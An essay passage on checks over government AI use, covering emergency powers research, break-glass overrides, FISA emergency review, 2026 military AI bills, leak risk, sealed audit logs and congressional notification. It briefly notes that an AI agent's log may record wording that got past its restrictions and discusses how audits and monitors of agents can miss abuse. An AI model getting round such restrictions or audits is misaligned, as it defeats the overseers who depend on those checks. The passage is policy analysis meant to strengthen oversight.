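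In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that the laws Congress passed in the 1970s to restrain presidents have largely failed, because Congress has to enforce them when it most depends on the executive. In a 2006 essay, Vermeule made a related objection to Bruce Ackerman's proposal that emergency powers should lapse unless increasingly large majorities in Congress renew them. Legislators too frightened to resist a president after an attack may also be too frightened to keep such a law, which they could repeal by an ordinary vote.

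Posner and Vermeule think presidents are still constrained, but more by elections and public opinion than by statutes. A president whom people distrust gets less done, so a well-meaning one has reason to accept limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing members of the other party. On this view, a president might invite outside key-holders to supervise government AI simply to win public trust. They add that wealthy democracies very rarely become dictatorships.

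The history of the National Emergencies Act and the War Powers Resolution supports the claim that legal limits do not work. The tariff ruling is evidence against that claim, because the court blocked one of the president's main economic policies based on the wording of a 1977 statute, and he ended the tariffs at once.

The claim that legal limits are unnecessary depends on the public finding out what the president does, which would be harder if the president's staff were AI. Some evidence from human governments also weighs against the claim. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), whom Bjørnskov and Voigt cite, found that democratic decline often starts with a state of emergency, though countries already in trouble may also declare more emergencies.

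### Whether wider powers save lives

If executives use emergency powers well, countries that grant them more of these powers should lose fewer people in disasters. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt set out to test this. They had already introduced an index of emergency powers in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2016). The index scores six features of a country's constitution from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean that the constitution favours the executive more.

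Three of the features concern how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must consent, and which events justify it. The other three concern the powers the executive gains, which may include dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, and seizing property or censoring the media. Bjørnskov and Voigt average each group to get one score for ease and one for powers.

In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt applied the index to natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. Each of their 1,511 observations is a country in a year when a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of its people. They used a regression to estimate how the logarithm of the number killed varied with the two scores, controlling for the number of people affected, earlier deaths, population, income, form of government and other factors.

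Expected deaths were about 2.2 times as high at the highest powers score as at the lowest, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 4 times. Deaths are in logarithms, so this multiple is e^0.807, where 0.807 is the coefficient on the score (standard error 0.296). When two countries differ fully on just one of the three powers, the one with the higher score has about 31% more expected deaths. For floods and other water-related disasters, the multiple across the full scale is about 3.5. The power to suspend rights had the clearest link with deaths.

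Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found more conflict in countries with wider emergency powers, and more regulation and government spending there after larger disasters. They write that violations of physical integrity, which include torture and political killings, also worsened in those countries after severe disasters, but the estimate in their table is close to zero and not statistically significant.

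The main finding could also have other causes. Constitutions rarely change, so the study mostly compares different countries, and a badly run state might have both sweeping emergency clauses and deadly disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt did check whether countries with more severe disasters had adopted more permissive clauses, and found almost no correlation.

The results did not depend on whether a government had declared an emergency, which is a harder problem for their explanation. If misuse of emergency powers caused the deaths, the effect should be strongest where a declaration had made those powers available. They suggest that the clauses affect how governments behave even without a declaration, but their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise.

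The index is also a poor guide to the United States, where most emergency powers come from statutes rather than the constitution. And it measures powers such as censoring newspapers, which are very different from those in the flood request. Letting one official send boats might help rescue people, but censorship would not. The study is therefore better evidence for limiting the powers an emergency makes available than for requiring more approvals.

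The evidence on approvals is mixed, and some of it supports Hamilton. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, disasters killed about 31% fewer people where the constitution made consent to an emergency declaration easiest than where it made consent hardest. This result was only weakly significant, and it was not significant in the full sample. Another test by Bjørnskov and Voigt, however, found more deaths among people affected by earthquakes and floods where emergencies were easier to declare.

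Outside the OECD, presidential democracies also lost about 39% fewer people than parliamentary ones, although the full sample showed almost no difference. This is limited evidence in favor of a single executive. The 39% figure excludes the United States, which belongs to the OECD. A presidential system also does not necessarily have fewer checks, because presidents face separately elected legislatures, whereas a prime minister usually leads the majority in parliament.

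### When leaders break the emergency rules

A consent requirement is of little use if leaders ignore it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, studied 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve declarations.

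Leaders who expect a second chamber to be slow or hostile may bypass it. Officials reportedly responded similarly to Noem's approval rule by keeping contracts just under its limit. But the link between second chambers and rule-breaking could partly follow from the definition, because a leader can break a rule requiring a second chamber's approval only in a country that has one. The finding on two-chamber systems is also based on only 97 emergencies, all declared in response to domestic events, according to an abstract by Bjørnskov and colleagues.

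In the same 97 cases, unlawful emergencies were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one, which weakens the argument that looser rules would keep leaders within the law. Bjørnskov and Voigt likewise found in their study of the pandemic, *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), that more permissive emergency provisions went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour.

The pandemic also reversed an earlier pattern. In 2020 and 2021, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. Governments acting in a hurry may have been more likely to break a rule where the rules were more detailed. A good legal record did not ensure that a government followed its emergency rules, so it would be risky to give officials a broad emergency exemption from AI checks and trust them to stay within it.

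## Emergency overrides that are reviewed afterwards

A break-glass override is a much narrower exemption than a declared national emergency. It lets one person act immediately without the usual approval, but it raises an alert, leaves a record and leads to a review by someone else. The name comes from fire alarms that anyone can use by breaking a pane of glass, which leaves a visible trace.

Software designers adopted the idea because they cannot foresee every situation. Preuveneers and Joosen (2014), in *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass*, trace it to the researcher Povey, who argued that an organisation's access rules will always differ from what it needs. In their example, a Belgian doctor sees a patient while on call at an out-of-hours centre. After the shift, the doctor must use an emergency override, known as "breaking the glass", to open their own report,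 even to discuss it with the patient's regular doctor.

### The steps of an override

The first step is to identify who is using the override. If users shared an emergency password, reviewers could not tell who had used it. On the sample screen that Preuveneers and Joosen show, users see a warning that they are about to override patient security. They must enter a name, a password and a reason, and the system then logs everything they do and flags it as an exception.

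A user's stated reason for an override gives the reviewer something to check, but it may be false. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records that relies less on the user's word. The system uses evidence about the patient to infer whether there is an emergency and to determine how much of the record to open.

The override should also expire automatically, because America's national emergencies show how long special powers can last when someone has to act to end them. While the action is under way, the system alerts someone other than the user, and that person can step in. A reviewer later reads the record and either ratifies or reverses the action, and anyone who misused the override faces a penalty. Povey wanted to make reversal easier by letting users make provisional transactions that the system could roll back. This would work for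 a payment to a flooded town, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of a file that someone has already read.

Engineers who run large computer systems use overrides during outages and attacks, and some organisations keep a few powerful accounts permanently ready for this. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that such accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve, citing a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used an account with elevated access. It recommends emergency accounts that have no powers of their own and can only request temporary ones. A government AI agent with permanent emergency powers would pose the same danger, because an intruder who took over the agent would also gain its powers.

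The paper also proposes that several people approve each emergency request, which turns the override back into joint approval. That may suit a company with engineers on call day and night, but for the grid request it would bring back the delay the override is meant to avoid.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have used overrides for decades, and in some they became routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system in which staff could authorise themselves to open a record. Staff had opened about half of some 100,000 patient records this way, according to a later summary in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021). Rostad and Edsberg concluded that these uses were too frequent and widespread to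 count as exceptions. Nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave were ready-made or uninformative. The informative reasons did show which everyday needs the access rules had missed.

A hospital in Porto had a similar problem, because Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists read reports that contain genetic information. From May 2009 the hospital showed everyone else a warning and made them give a reason before going further. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the group up to the end of 2012. Users gave up after the warning in 45% of cases and went ahead in 55%. The warning may have prevented less access than the 45% suggests, because 93% of those who gave up closed the browser, and some may have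 tried again.

Overrides also far outnumbered permitted uses. People outside the group accounted for 84% of successful accesses to genetic reports, the same share as before the warning existed. One of the three heaviest users claimed urgency for 134 of 137 overrides, and another ticked "I belong to the authorised group" all 131 times. About half of those who typed their own reason said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test, which, if true, means the hospital's list of authorised staff was a bigger problem than snooping.

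Abuse is hard to find when there are too many access records to read. The University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million in a single week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). At a minute each, reading them would take nearly 1,700 people working full time. Hospitals therefore tended to investigate only after a complaint, or when the patient was famous. The paper proposes that software first set aside the accesses it can explain, so that people need to check only the rest. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor would explain why that doctor opened the file.

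Software can also look for suspicious patterns. Yeng and colleagues simulated a year of logs for a hospital with 53 employees, including activity by intruders using stolen passwords, and tested nine standard classifiers on the logs. The best one caught 88% of the cases where an account was used maliciously on a given day, with almost no false alarms. But the simulated intruders opened more files than ordinary staff, which made them easier to spot. An official who ran one search for a dozen named politicians would not stand out in that way.

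The best evidence that later review changes behaviour comes from a 2018 trial at a large academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system had caught opening records without permission. That night, 219 of them received an email saying that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. Over the seven-month trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

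The centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the emails worked without immediate punishment, though the recipients may well have expected to be punished. Sending the emails quickly probably mattered too. In the group that got no warning, 27% of the 326 repeat violations came within 10 days of the first, so a monthly audit would have come too late to prevent many of them.

The trial is a limited guide to government. It took place at one institution and measured only repeat offences. In nearly all of these, the employee went back to the same patient's record, which looks more like curiosity about a particular person than a plan. An official searching for material against an opponent has more to gain, and may need only one look. One of the three authors also worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

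### Seven days, then a court

Under American surveillance law, a court reviews emergency overrides. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance inside the country for foreign intelligence. *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA Denials* (2018), from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, reports that the court's rules require the government to file at least seven days before it wants to begin. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

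*50 USC 1805*, as published on Congress.wiki, lets the government act before it gets a court order if the attorney general reasonably determines that an emergency leaves no time to get one first and that the facts would justify one. A judge must be told of the decision when the attorney general makes it.

PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1824* summarises a similar FISA rule for physical searches. The emergency authority ends when officials have the information they wanted, when the court refuses the application, or after seven days. If the court issues no order, the government generally cannot use what it found in legal or official proceedings. It also cannot disclose information about an American without that person's consent, unless the attorney general approves the disclosure to prevent death or serious harm. An official who invokes the emergency authority without good grounds therefore risks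 being unable to use what the search found, even if nobody proves bad faith.

The law also requires the government to report how many times it used emergency surveillance and how often the court later approved or refused it (Justia, *Sec. 1807*). A count like this would have quickly revealed the problem in the Norwegian hospital.

Congress has lengthened the deadline over time. In 1994 the attorney general had 24 hours to apply after authorising an emergency search, according to Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994). A longer deadline gives lawyers time to prepare a proper application, but it can also let an unjustified search run for longer before a judge considers it.

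The court seldom denies an application. FPRI reports that the court counted 1,485 applications in 2016, of which it denied 8 in full and 26 in part. The Justice Department reported no denials because it counted only final applications. The low number of denials could mean that officials prepare their cases carefully because they know a judge will read them, or that the judges are too deferential. Either way, the president can dismiss the attorney general but not the judges.

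A refusal also comes too late to keep the information from the people who collected it. They may not be able to use a recorded conversation in court, but they still know what was said.

### When the prospect of review deters abuse

Later review prevents abuse mainly by making officials expect to be caught. An official who weighs only personal gain and loss will refrain from abuse if p × F > G, where p is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the official's loss from the penalty, and G is the gain from the abuse.

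The probability p that an abuse is punished depends on several steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers read 10% of overrides, recognise 70% of the abuses they read, and secure a punishment in half of those cases. Then p is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 3.5%, and the penalty has to be about 29 times the official's gain to deter the abuse. If reviewers read every override, p rises to 35%, and a penalty of about three times the gain is enough.

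Routine use of overrides is so damaging because it overwhelms the people who review them. An office that can read 50 overrides a week will read only 1% of them if there are 5,000, and AI agents could easily generate that many. When the number rises, the agency should find out which ordinary task keeps triggering the override and change the normal rule, as the Norwegian findings suggest.

The threat of punishment can fail for other reasons. An official who successfully uses AI to seize power will also control the reviewers, and so will face no penalty. A president can pardon a loyal subordinate for federal crimes. If the reviewer answers to the person under review, p may be close to zero from the start. Since *Slaughter*, this has been a problem for almost any senior reviewer within the executive. Punishment also does nothing for the victim of an irreversible act, such as a strike on the wrong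 house.

Harsh penalties can also cause false blocks, because an officer who could lose a career over an honest mistake may let an attacker carry on rather than use the override. FISA requires the attorney general's judgement to be reasonable, and a similar test would suit other overrides. Reviewers could then save punishment for people who gave false reasons or went beyond what the emergency required.

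The threat of punishment after a review does not deter an AI agent, which has no career to lose. If an agent can invoke the override by itself, a review may find its mistakes, but the threat deters only the people who configured the agent or gave it the task.

### The 2026 bills on military AI

Three Democratic senators introduced bills in 2026 to limit the Pentagon's use of AI, after its dispute with Anthropic. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would prohibit three uses. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, lists them as launching or detonating nuclear weapons, conducting domestic mass surveillance, and killing with autonomous weapons without human involvement. The nuclear ban would not require a second person to approve a launch, since the summary leaves that decision "solely with the Commander in Chief".

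The summary leaves out a waiver that became the most disputed part of the bill. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the defence secretary could use the restricted autonomous weapons by demonstrating "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association defended the exceptions as very strict, because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation, but he conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

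John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict said that national security bills often include waivers. He would rather require a vote of Congress to allow each weapon system that could kill civilians with little or no human intervention. Roberto González, an anthropologist who has written about automated warfare, objected to both the exception and the bill's basic rule, which requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term. He also asked what penalties anyone would face for breaking the law.

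The phrase "extraordinary circumstances" is a flawed test because it doesn't require urgency. Under FISA's emergency rule, the attorney general has to find that there is no time to get an order. A war is an extraordinary circumstance, but it can last for years, which leaves plenty of time to ask Congress. A better test would be whether the danger will do serious harm before Congress or another reviewer could act. A waiver is also broader than an override if it frees a whole weapon system from the rule rather than permitting one action. It is harder to end, too, because the president could veto a law cancelling it, whereas the FISA court can end an emergency search by refusing an application.

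Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced in June, comes closer to what Chappell wants. The defence secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress to use or field fully autonomous weapons. Passing one could take months, but developing a weapon takes months too. The bill exempts defensive systems, which are the most likely to need a response within seconds, although the Pentagon could try to apply the word "defensive" too broadly.

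NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that for other "high-consequence" uses, such as lethal targeting and cyber operations, the bill would require senior Pentagon leaders to sign off and Congress to be told. González doubted that this would restrain much, because one of the people who could sign off is Emil Michael, an undersecretary and former Uber executive who has strongly promoted military AI. Michael also answers to the defence secretary.

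Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, also from June, does more to make later review possible. It would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do. It would also require the military to keep detailed records of how it made decisions and chose targets, and would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Whistleblowers could send the alert if officials did not.

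The commander's final say may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Gizmodo warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. Time is another problem. Responsible Statecraft reports that the United States used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One commander approving them all would have had less than 90 seconds for each. The records would then be the stronger safeguard, if someone outside the chain of command read them.

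All three senators hoped to get their proposals into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Slotkin told NOTUS in June that she expected hers to be in the base text, which she took as a sign of support from both parties. Arms Control Today reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

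*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. Advocates were still pressing for stronger rules that month. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the bill.

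### An override for the grid, and none for the records

The grid request suits a break-glass override well because it is urgent and rare, and engineers can usually undo a disconnection. The table shows a possible rule for it beside FISA's.

| Step | FISA emergency authority | Possible rule for the grid request |
|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it | The attorney general | A named duty officer |
| Reason | No time to get an order, and facts that would justify one | Evidence of an intruder in the controls, and no time to reach the key-holders |
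| Scope | Surveillance or a search that the court could have approved | Disconnecting equipment in the United States, up to a fixed number of customers |
| Expiry | Seven days without an order | Six hours without approval |
| Alert | A judge, at the time of the decision | All key-holders and the grid's operator, at once |
| Review | The court | Two of five key-holders within six hours, then an investigator from outside the department |
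| If the reviewer refuses | The surveillance stops, and the government generally cannot use the results | Engineers restore the connection, and the officer answers for any false reason |

Six hours should be ample on the earlier assumptions, unless the attack also brings down the phones. After six hours, only the power to make further disconnections should lapse, and engineers should decide when it is safe to reconnect. If the AI system reconnected everything automatically, it might let the intruder back in or damage equipment.

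The limit on customers guards against an attacker who plants false signs of an intrusion to get the officer to cut off a city's power. A review would uncover the trick only after the blackout, so the rule has to cap the damage beforehand.

An override would also have helped in Texas in 2025. FEMA officials could have moved rescue teams immediately, within a spending cap, and Noem could have reviewed the decision the next day.

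The records request should have no emergency override, because it can wait for a judge and a later review can't undo what an official has learned from the results. The system's standing instructions should therefore prohibit emergency searches of this kind, and the official who wants the search should not be able to change those instructions alone.

If someone claimed that a politician on the list was about to take part in a violent attack, a much narrower override could cover this. It would allow a search about one named person and one stated threat to life, notify a judge at the same time, and send the results only to the investigators dealing with the threat. It would not allow a search for any offence by anyone on a list of opponents.

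## Leaks of sensitive logs and limited notification

Someone has to read a government AI's log to find out whether an official misused an emergency search or any of the system's other powers. But a detailed log is also worth stealing, so letting more people read it makes a leak more likely even as it makes abuse easier to catch.

### What a log can reveal

A log of the grid request would show which substations the system can disconnect, what kinds of intrusion it detects and how quickly it reacts. An attacker could use this to plan an intrusion that the system would not detect. A log from an intelligence system may name targets and expose sources and methods. For example, if the log includes a remark that only four people heard, their government can start looking for the informant among them.

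A log of the records request would contain the politicians' names and whatever the search found about them, so a leak would do some of the damage the check was meant to prevent. The flood log is the least sensitive, though it would still contain the addresses and bank details of people who had lost their homes.

An AI agent's log can also reveal more than an official's file, because it may list every document the agent opened, the options it rejected and the wording that got past its restrictions.

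### How the risk grows with each reader

If each of n people independently has a chance p of leaking a secret, the chance that they all keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of a leak is 7.7% for the eight congressional leaders who hear about the most sensitive covert actions, and 33% for 40 people, roughly the membership of the two intelligence committees.

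Telling overseers a secret adds more risk of a leak when fewer people already know it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of leaking. If 200 officials know, telling eight members of Congress raises the chance of a leak only from 87% to 88%. If AI does most of the work and only three officials know, telling the eight members raises it from 3% to 10.5%. Replacing staff with AI therefore strengthens the secrecy argument against telling Congress.

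The formula is misleading if readers differ a lot in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 38 of the 40 readers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other two each have a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then 22%. Excluding 30 of the careful readers would reduce it only to 20%, but excluding the two careless ones would reduce it to 4%. However, agencies seldom know in advance which readers are careless.

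The formula also ignores how much each person can leak. A senator who has heard a short briefing can reveal one operation, but a technician who runs the computers may be able to copy every log on them. In November 2026 Abraham Lemma, a former IT contractor at a spy satellite agency and two departments, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). Cullum (2026), in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, reported that an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division had pleaded guilty that August to passing defence secrets to a foreign government.

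Keeping logs inside the executive would not have stopped either man. Giving Congress its own copy would create a second place to steal from, so it would be safer for overseers to read the logs at the agency.

### Who leaks

Most of the evidence on leaks to the press points to the executive, although officials often say they cannot tell Congress a secret because it will leak. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) cites a mid-1980s survey of current and former senior officials in which 42% said they had leaked to the press at least once. Only half of those approached replied, and the question was not limited to classified information. The paper also cites a Senate Intelligence Committee study that found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986 and attributed 9% of them to Congress.

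The committee had an interest in that result and never published the study. The 9% also does not show that a member of Congress is less likely to leak than an official, because far more people in the executive know secrets. *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (Clark 2011) compiles a history of disclosures by Congress. According to Pozen, it also found that Congress has leaked far less often than the executive. He calls it the most careful study he has seen, though it relies on anecdotes. Within Congress, members were more likely to reveal secrets than their staff.

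The White House and Congress have blamed each other for leaks. After The Washington Post revealed that President Reagan had authorised covert action against Panama's leader, Manuel Noriega, a White House aide said the episode proved that Congress could not keep secrets. The two senior senators on the intelligence committee replied that reporters had called them before the committee was briefed, according to Time. But Congress does leak. Time also reported that several versions of the same committee's report on the Iran-contra affair, a secret arms deal, got out before the committee had finished its work.

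Pozen argues that the executive tolerates leaks because they are useful. Senior officials leak more than junior ones, since they know reporters and have policies to promote. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers could infer that any unpunished disclosure came from the White House, and presidents would lose a way of speaking without being quoted. Between 1917 and 2013, the government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media.

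In a reply to Pozen, Sagar (2013) put more weight on legal, technical and political obstacles to stopping leaks. Leakers are hard to catch, and the FBI identified only 14 suspects in five years (Federation of American Scientists, *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years*, 2010). But if Pozen is right, an official who keeps a secret from Congress may be protecting the executive's control over disclosure as well as the secret.

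Recent prosecutions suggest that contractors are a particular danger, but prosecutions are a poor sample if senior leakers usually escape charges. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested a contractor accused of repeatedly opening intelligence reports unrelated to his work and passing information to a journalist. Another contractor, indicted in January, allegedly told a reporter that he would go quiet "just to see if anyone starts asking questions", according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*. If these accusations are true, closer monitoring of who opens which file might have prevented more harm than keeping information from Congress.

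### Checking a log without reading all of it

The most secretive design is a sealed log. The system encrypts the log, and nobody reads it unless a judge finds good reason to open it. To keep officials from altering the log unnoticed, the system can send an outside body a short digital fingerprint of each day's entries. The fingerprint does not reveal what the log contains, but it will no longer match the log if anyone later changes an entry.

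A sealed log is of little use if nobody suspects an abuse, and the politicians in the records request might never learn of the search. The judge could therefore also open entries at random. If the judge opens 5% of them, the chance of catching a single abusive search is only 5%, but the chance of catching at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, by the same formula used for leaks.

Several parties could instead hold parts of the key to the log. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Any two parties can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone is compatible with every possible key. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of parties needed to three.

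Suppose opening the log requires three of five key-holders, and each has a 1% chance of leaking their part of the key. The chance that at least three do so is about 0.001%. If five people could each read the log alone, and each had the same 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 4.9%. Splitting the key no longer protects the log once it is opened, because everyone present then knows its contents. The scheme also fails if an intruder copies the entries before the system encrypts them, or if the president can order three of the five to keep the log shut.

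Regular summaries give overseers more information. An agency might report how many searches its system ran, for what purposes, and how many named an elected official. This keeps the details secret, but the agency chooses the categories, so it could truthfully describe the records request as "12 fraud inquiries".

Software could also audit every log entry and report only apparent breaches, such as a search that names a candidate for office without citing a court order. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it an open research question whether AI could audit the executive's AI without revealing sensitive information.

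How well limited notification protects secrets would depend heavily on the rate of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system takes a million actions a month, 10 of them abusive, and that the auditor catches 90% of abuses but wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate actions. Overseers would receive 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, each of which could expose a lawful secret. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.001% would cut the false alerts to about 10. The auditing software would also have to read everything, which makes it a target for thieves, and whoever writes its rules could leave gaps in them.

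### What the law already requires

Congress has already set rules for who must be told about some secret operations, and when. A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. The president must approve it in a written "finding" and normally report the finding to both congressional intelligence committees before the action begins.

In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can limit notice of a secret action to the "Gang of Eight". These are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the two party leaders in the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. This is the best-known form of limited notification, in which only a small, named group of overseers learns of a secret action.

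The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* also limits this secrecy. The president must give the eight leaders written reasons for the secrecy. Within 180 days, the president must either let all the committees' members see the finding or give new reasons for withholding it. Meanwhile, the other members must receive a general description. The president must also record which members received the finding and when, which should make later disputes over who knew easy to settle.

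A separate rule in the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. An operation is sensitive if it targets a foreign country or terrorist group outside acknowledged hostilities and carries a medium or high risk of, for example, side effects, retaliation or unwanted detection.

| Type of action | Who must hear of it | When |
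|---|---|---|
| Covert action, normal rule | Both intelligence committees | Before it begins |
| Covert action, limited notice | The Gang of Eight, with a general description for the other committee members | Before it begins |
| Covert action, no advance notice | Both intelligence committees, with the reasons for the delay | "In a timely fashion" |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | The defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
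| Other military cyber activity | The defence committees | At a quarterly briefing |

None of these rules gives anyone in Congress a veto. They also leave the executive some choice about whom to tell, because the covert-action law exempts "traditional" military activities. Congress should normally hear of a hacking operation beforehand if officials call it covert action, but may hear two days after it ends if they call it military.

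An AI counterattack on a foreign power grid would probably require a 48-hour notice, but disconnecting American equipment would not. None of these rules cover the records request, because it is a domestic search rather than an operation abroad.

Giving full committees access discloses the most. Members from both parties can compare what they have heard and follow a programme for years, which is valuable if a system's behaviour changes with each new model. If each person informed has an independent 1% chance of leaking, telling 40 people rather than 8 raises the chance of a leak by about 25 percentage points. That may be too much risk for the location of a target, but the rules governing an AI system are usually less sensitive than the details of any one operation, so whole committees could see the rules while fewer people see the operational details.

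### Iran and Venezuela

Three military operations in 2025 and 2026 led to disputes over whom the administration should have told. Before the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration briefed the senior Republicans on the two intelligence committees but not the senior Democrats, according to Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025). One of those Democrats, Jim Himes, said he learned of the attack on Twitter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says 'Gang of Eight' has yet to be briefed*. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said he had received only a "courtesy call".

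The White House replied that it could not reach Jeffries before the strikes and briefed him afterwards. It also said it had no duty to call anyone, because the president was using his own constitutional authority. The covert-action law did not clearly apply to strikes that the government acknowledged, but the War Powers Resolution requires presidents to consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance". A general fear of leaks would not explain why the administration briefed one party's intelligence leaders but not the other's.

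On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Democrats said the administration had misled them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told lawmakers in November that the United States did not intend to invade and lacked the legal authority to do so. Critics also had a precedent for advance notice, as Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* reports that the Obama administration briefed members of the Gang of Eight on events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

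President Trump said he had not told Congress about the raid beforehand because "Congress has a tendency to leak", Michigan Public (2026) reported. Rubio gave the same reason, but in the same interview he thanked news organisations that had learned of the raid in advance and held the story, according to Newsday (2026). The plan had therefore leaked without Congress, and Rubio later blamed a Pentagon contractor.

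Rubio's other argument was better. He told a Senate hearing that the raid was not a realistic option until late December, after negotiations had failed, and that it was "trigger-based", meaning that several conditions had to be met within a short period, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was 'trigger-based operation'*. So he could not have given the eight leaders a date, but he could have told them that the president had approved a raid if the conditions were met. AI systems that act on standing rules also depend on preset conditions, so officials need to tell overseers about those conditions when they set them.

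The administration did notify the Gang of Eight before it attacked Iran again on 28 February. Rubio briefed the group for an hour four days earlier and reached seven of the eight by phone just before the strikes, a US official told Gringlas (2026), in *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*. The armed services committees were notified only after the strikes had begun. Within two days, the attack was reported to have killed Iran's supreme leader, so the strikes seem to have surprised Iran despite the briefing. One success is weak evidence that such briefings are safe, since eight people who each had a 1% chance of leaking a secret would still keep it 92% of the time.

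The briefing gave Congress little control. Democrats who attended classified briefings complained that they heard few details and saw no evidence of an imminent threat, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran*. NOTUS's *Rapid U.S. Military Operation in Iran Hasn't Sparked Quick Response by Congress* reported that Mark Warner, one of the eight, called Congress "totally" irrelevant so far, "because we've not used our power".

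### Leaks that exposed abuses, and leaders who could not ask for help

Secrecy can also protect wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues credit people who spoke up with exposing scandals, including through the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance. A leak can help official overseers too. After someone leaked a government white paper, the intelligence committees received two classified legal memos that the executive had long withheld, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Leak of White Paper Boosts Intelligence Oversight*.

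Leaks are an unreliable safeguard, however. Pozen finds that most leakers have no interest in reporting wrongdoing, and that the rest have little legal protection if they reveal classified information to the public. A leak that exposes an abuse may also expose an informant. These are reasons to give overseers enough information that they do not have to depend on leaks.

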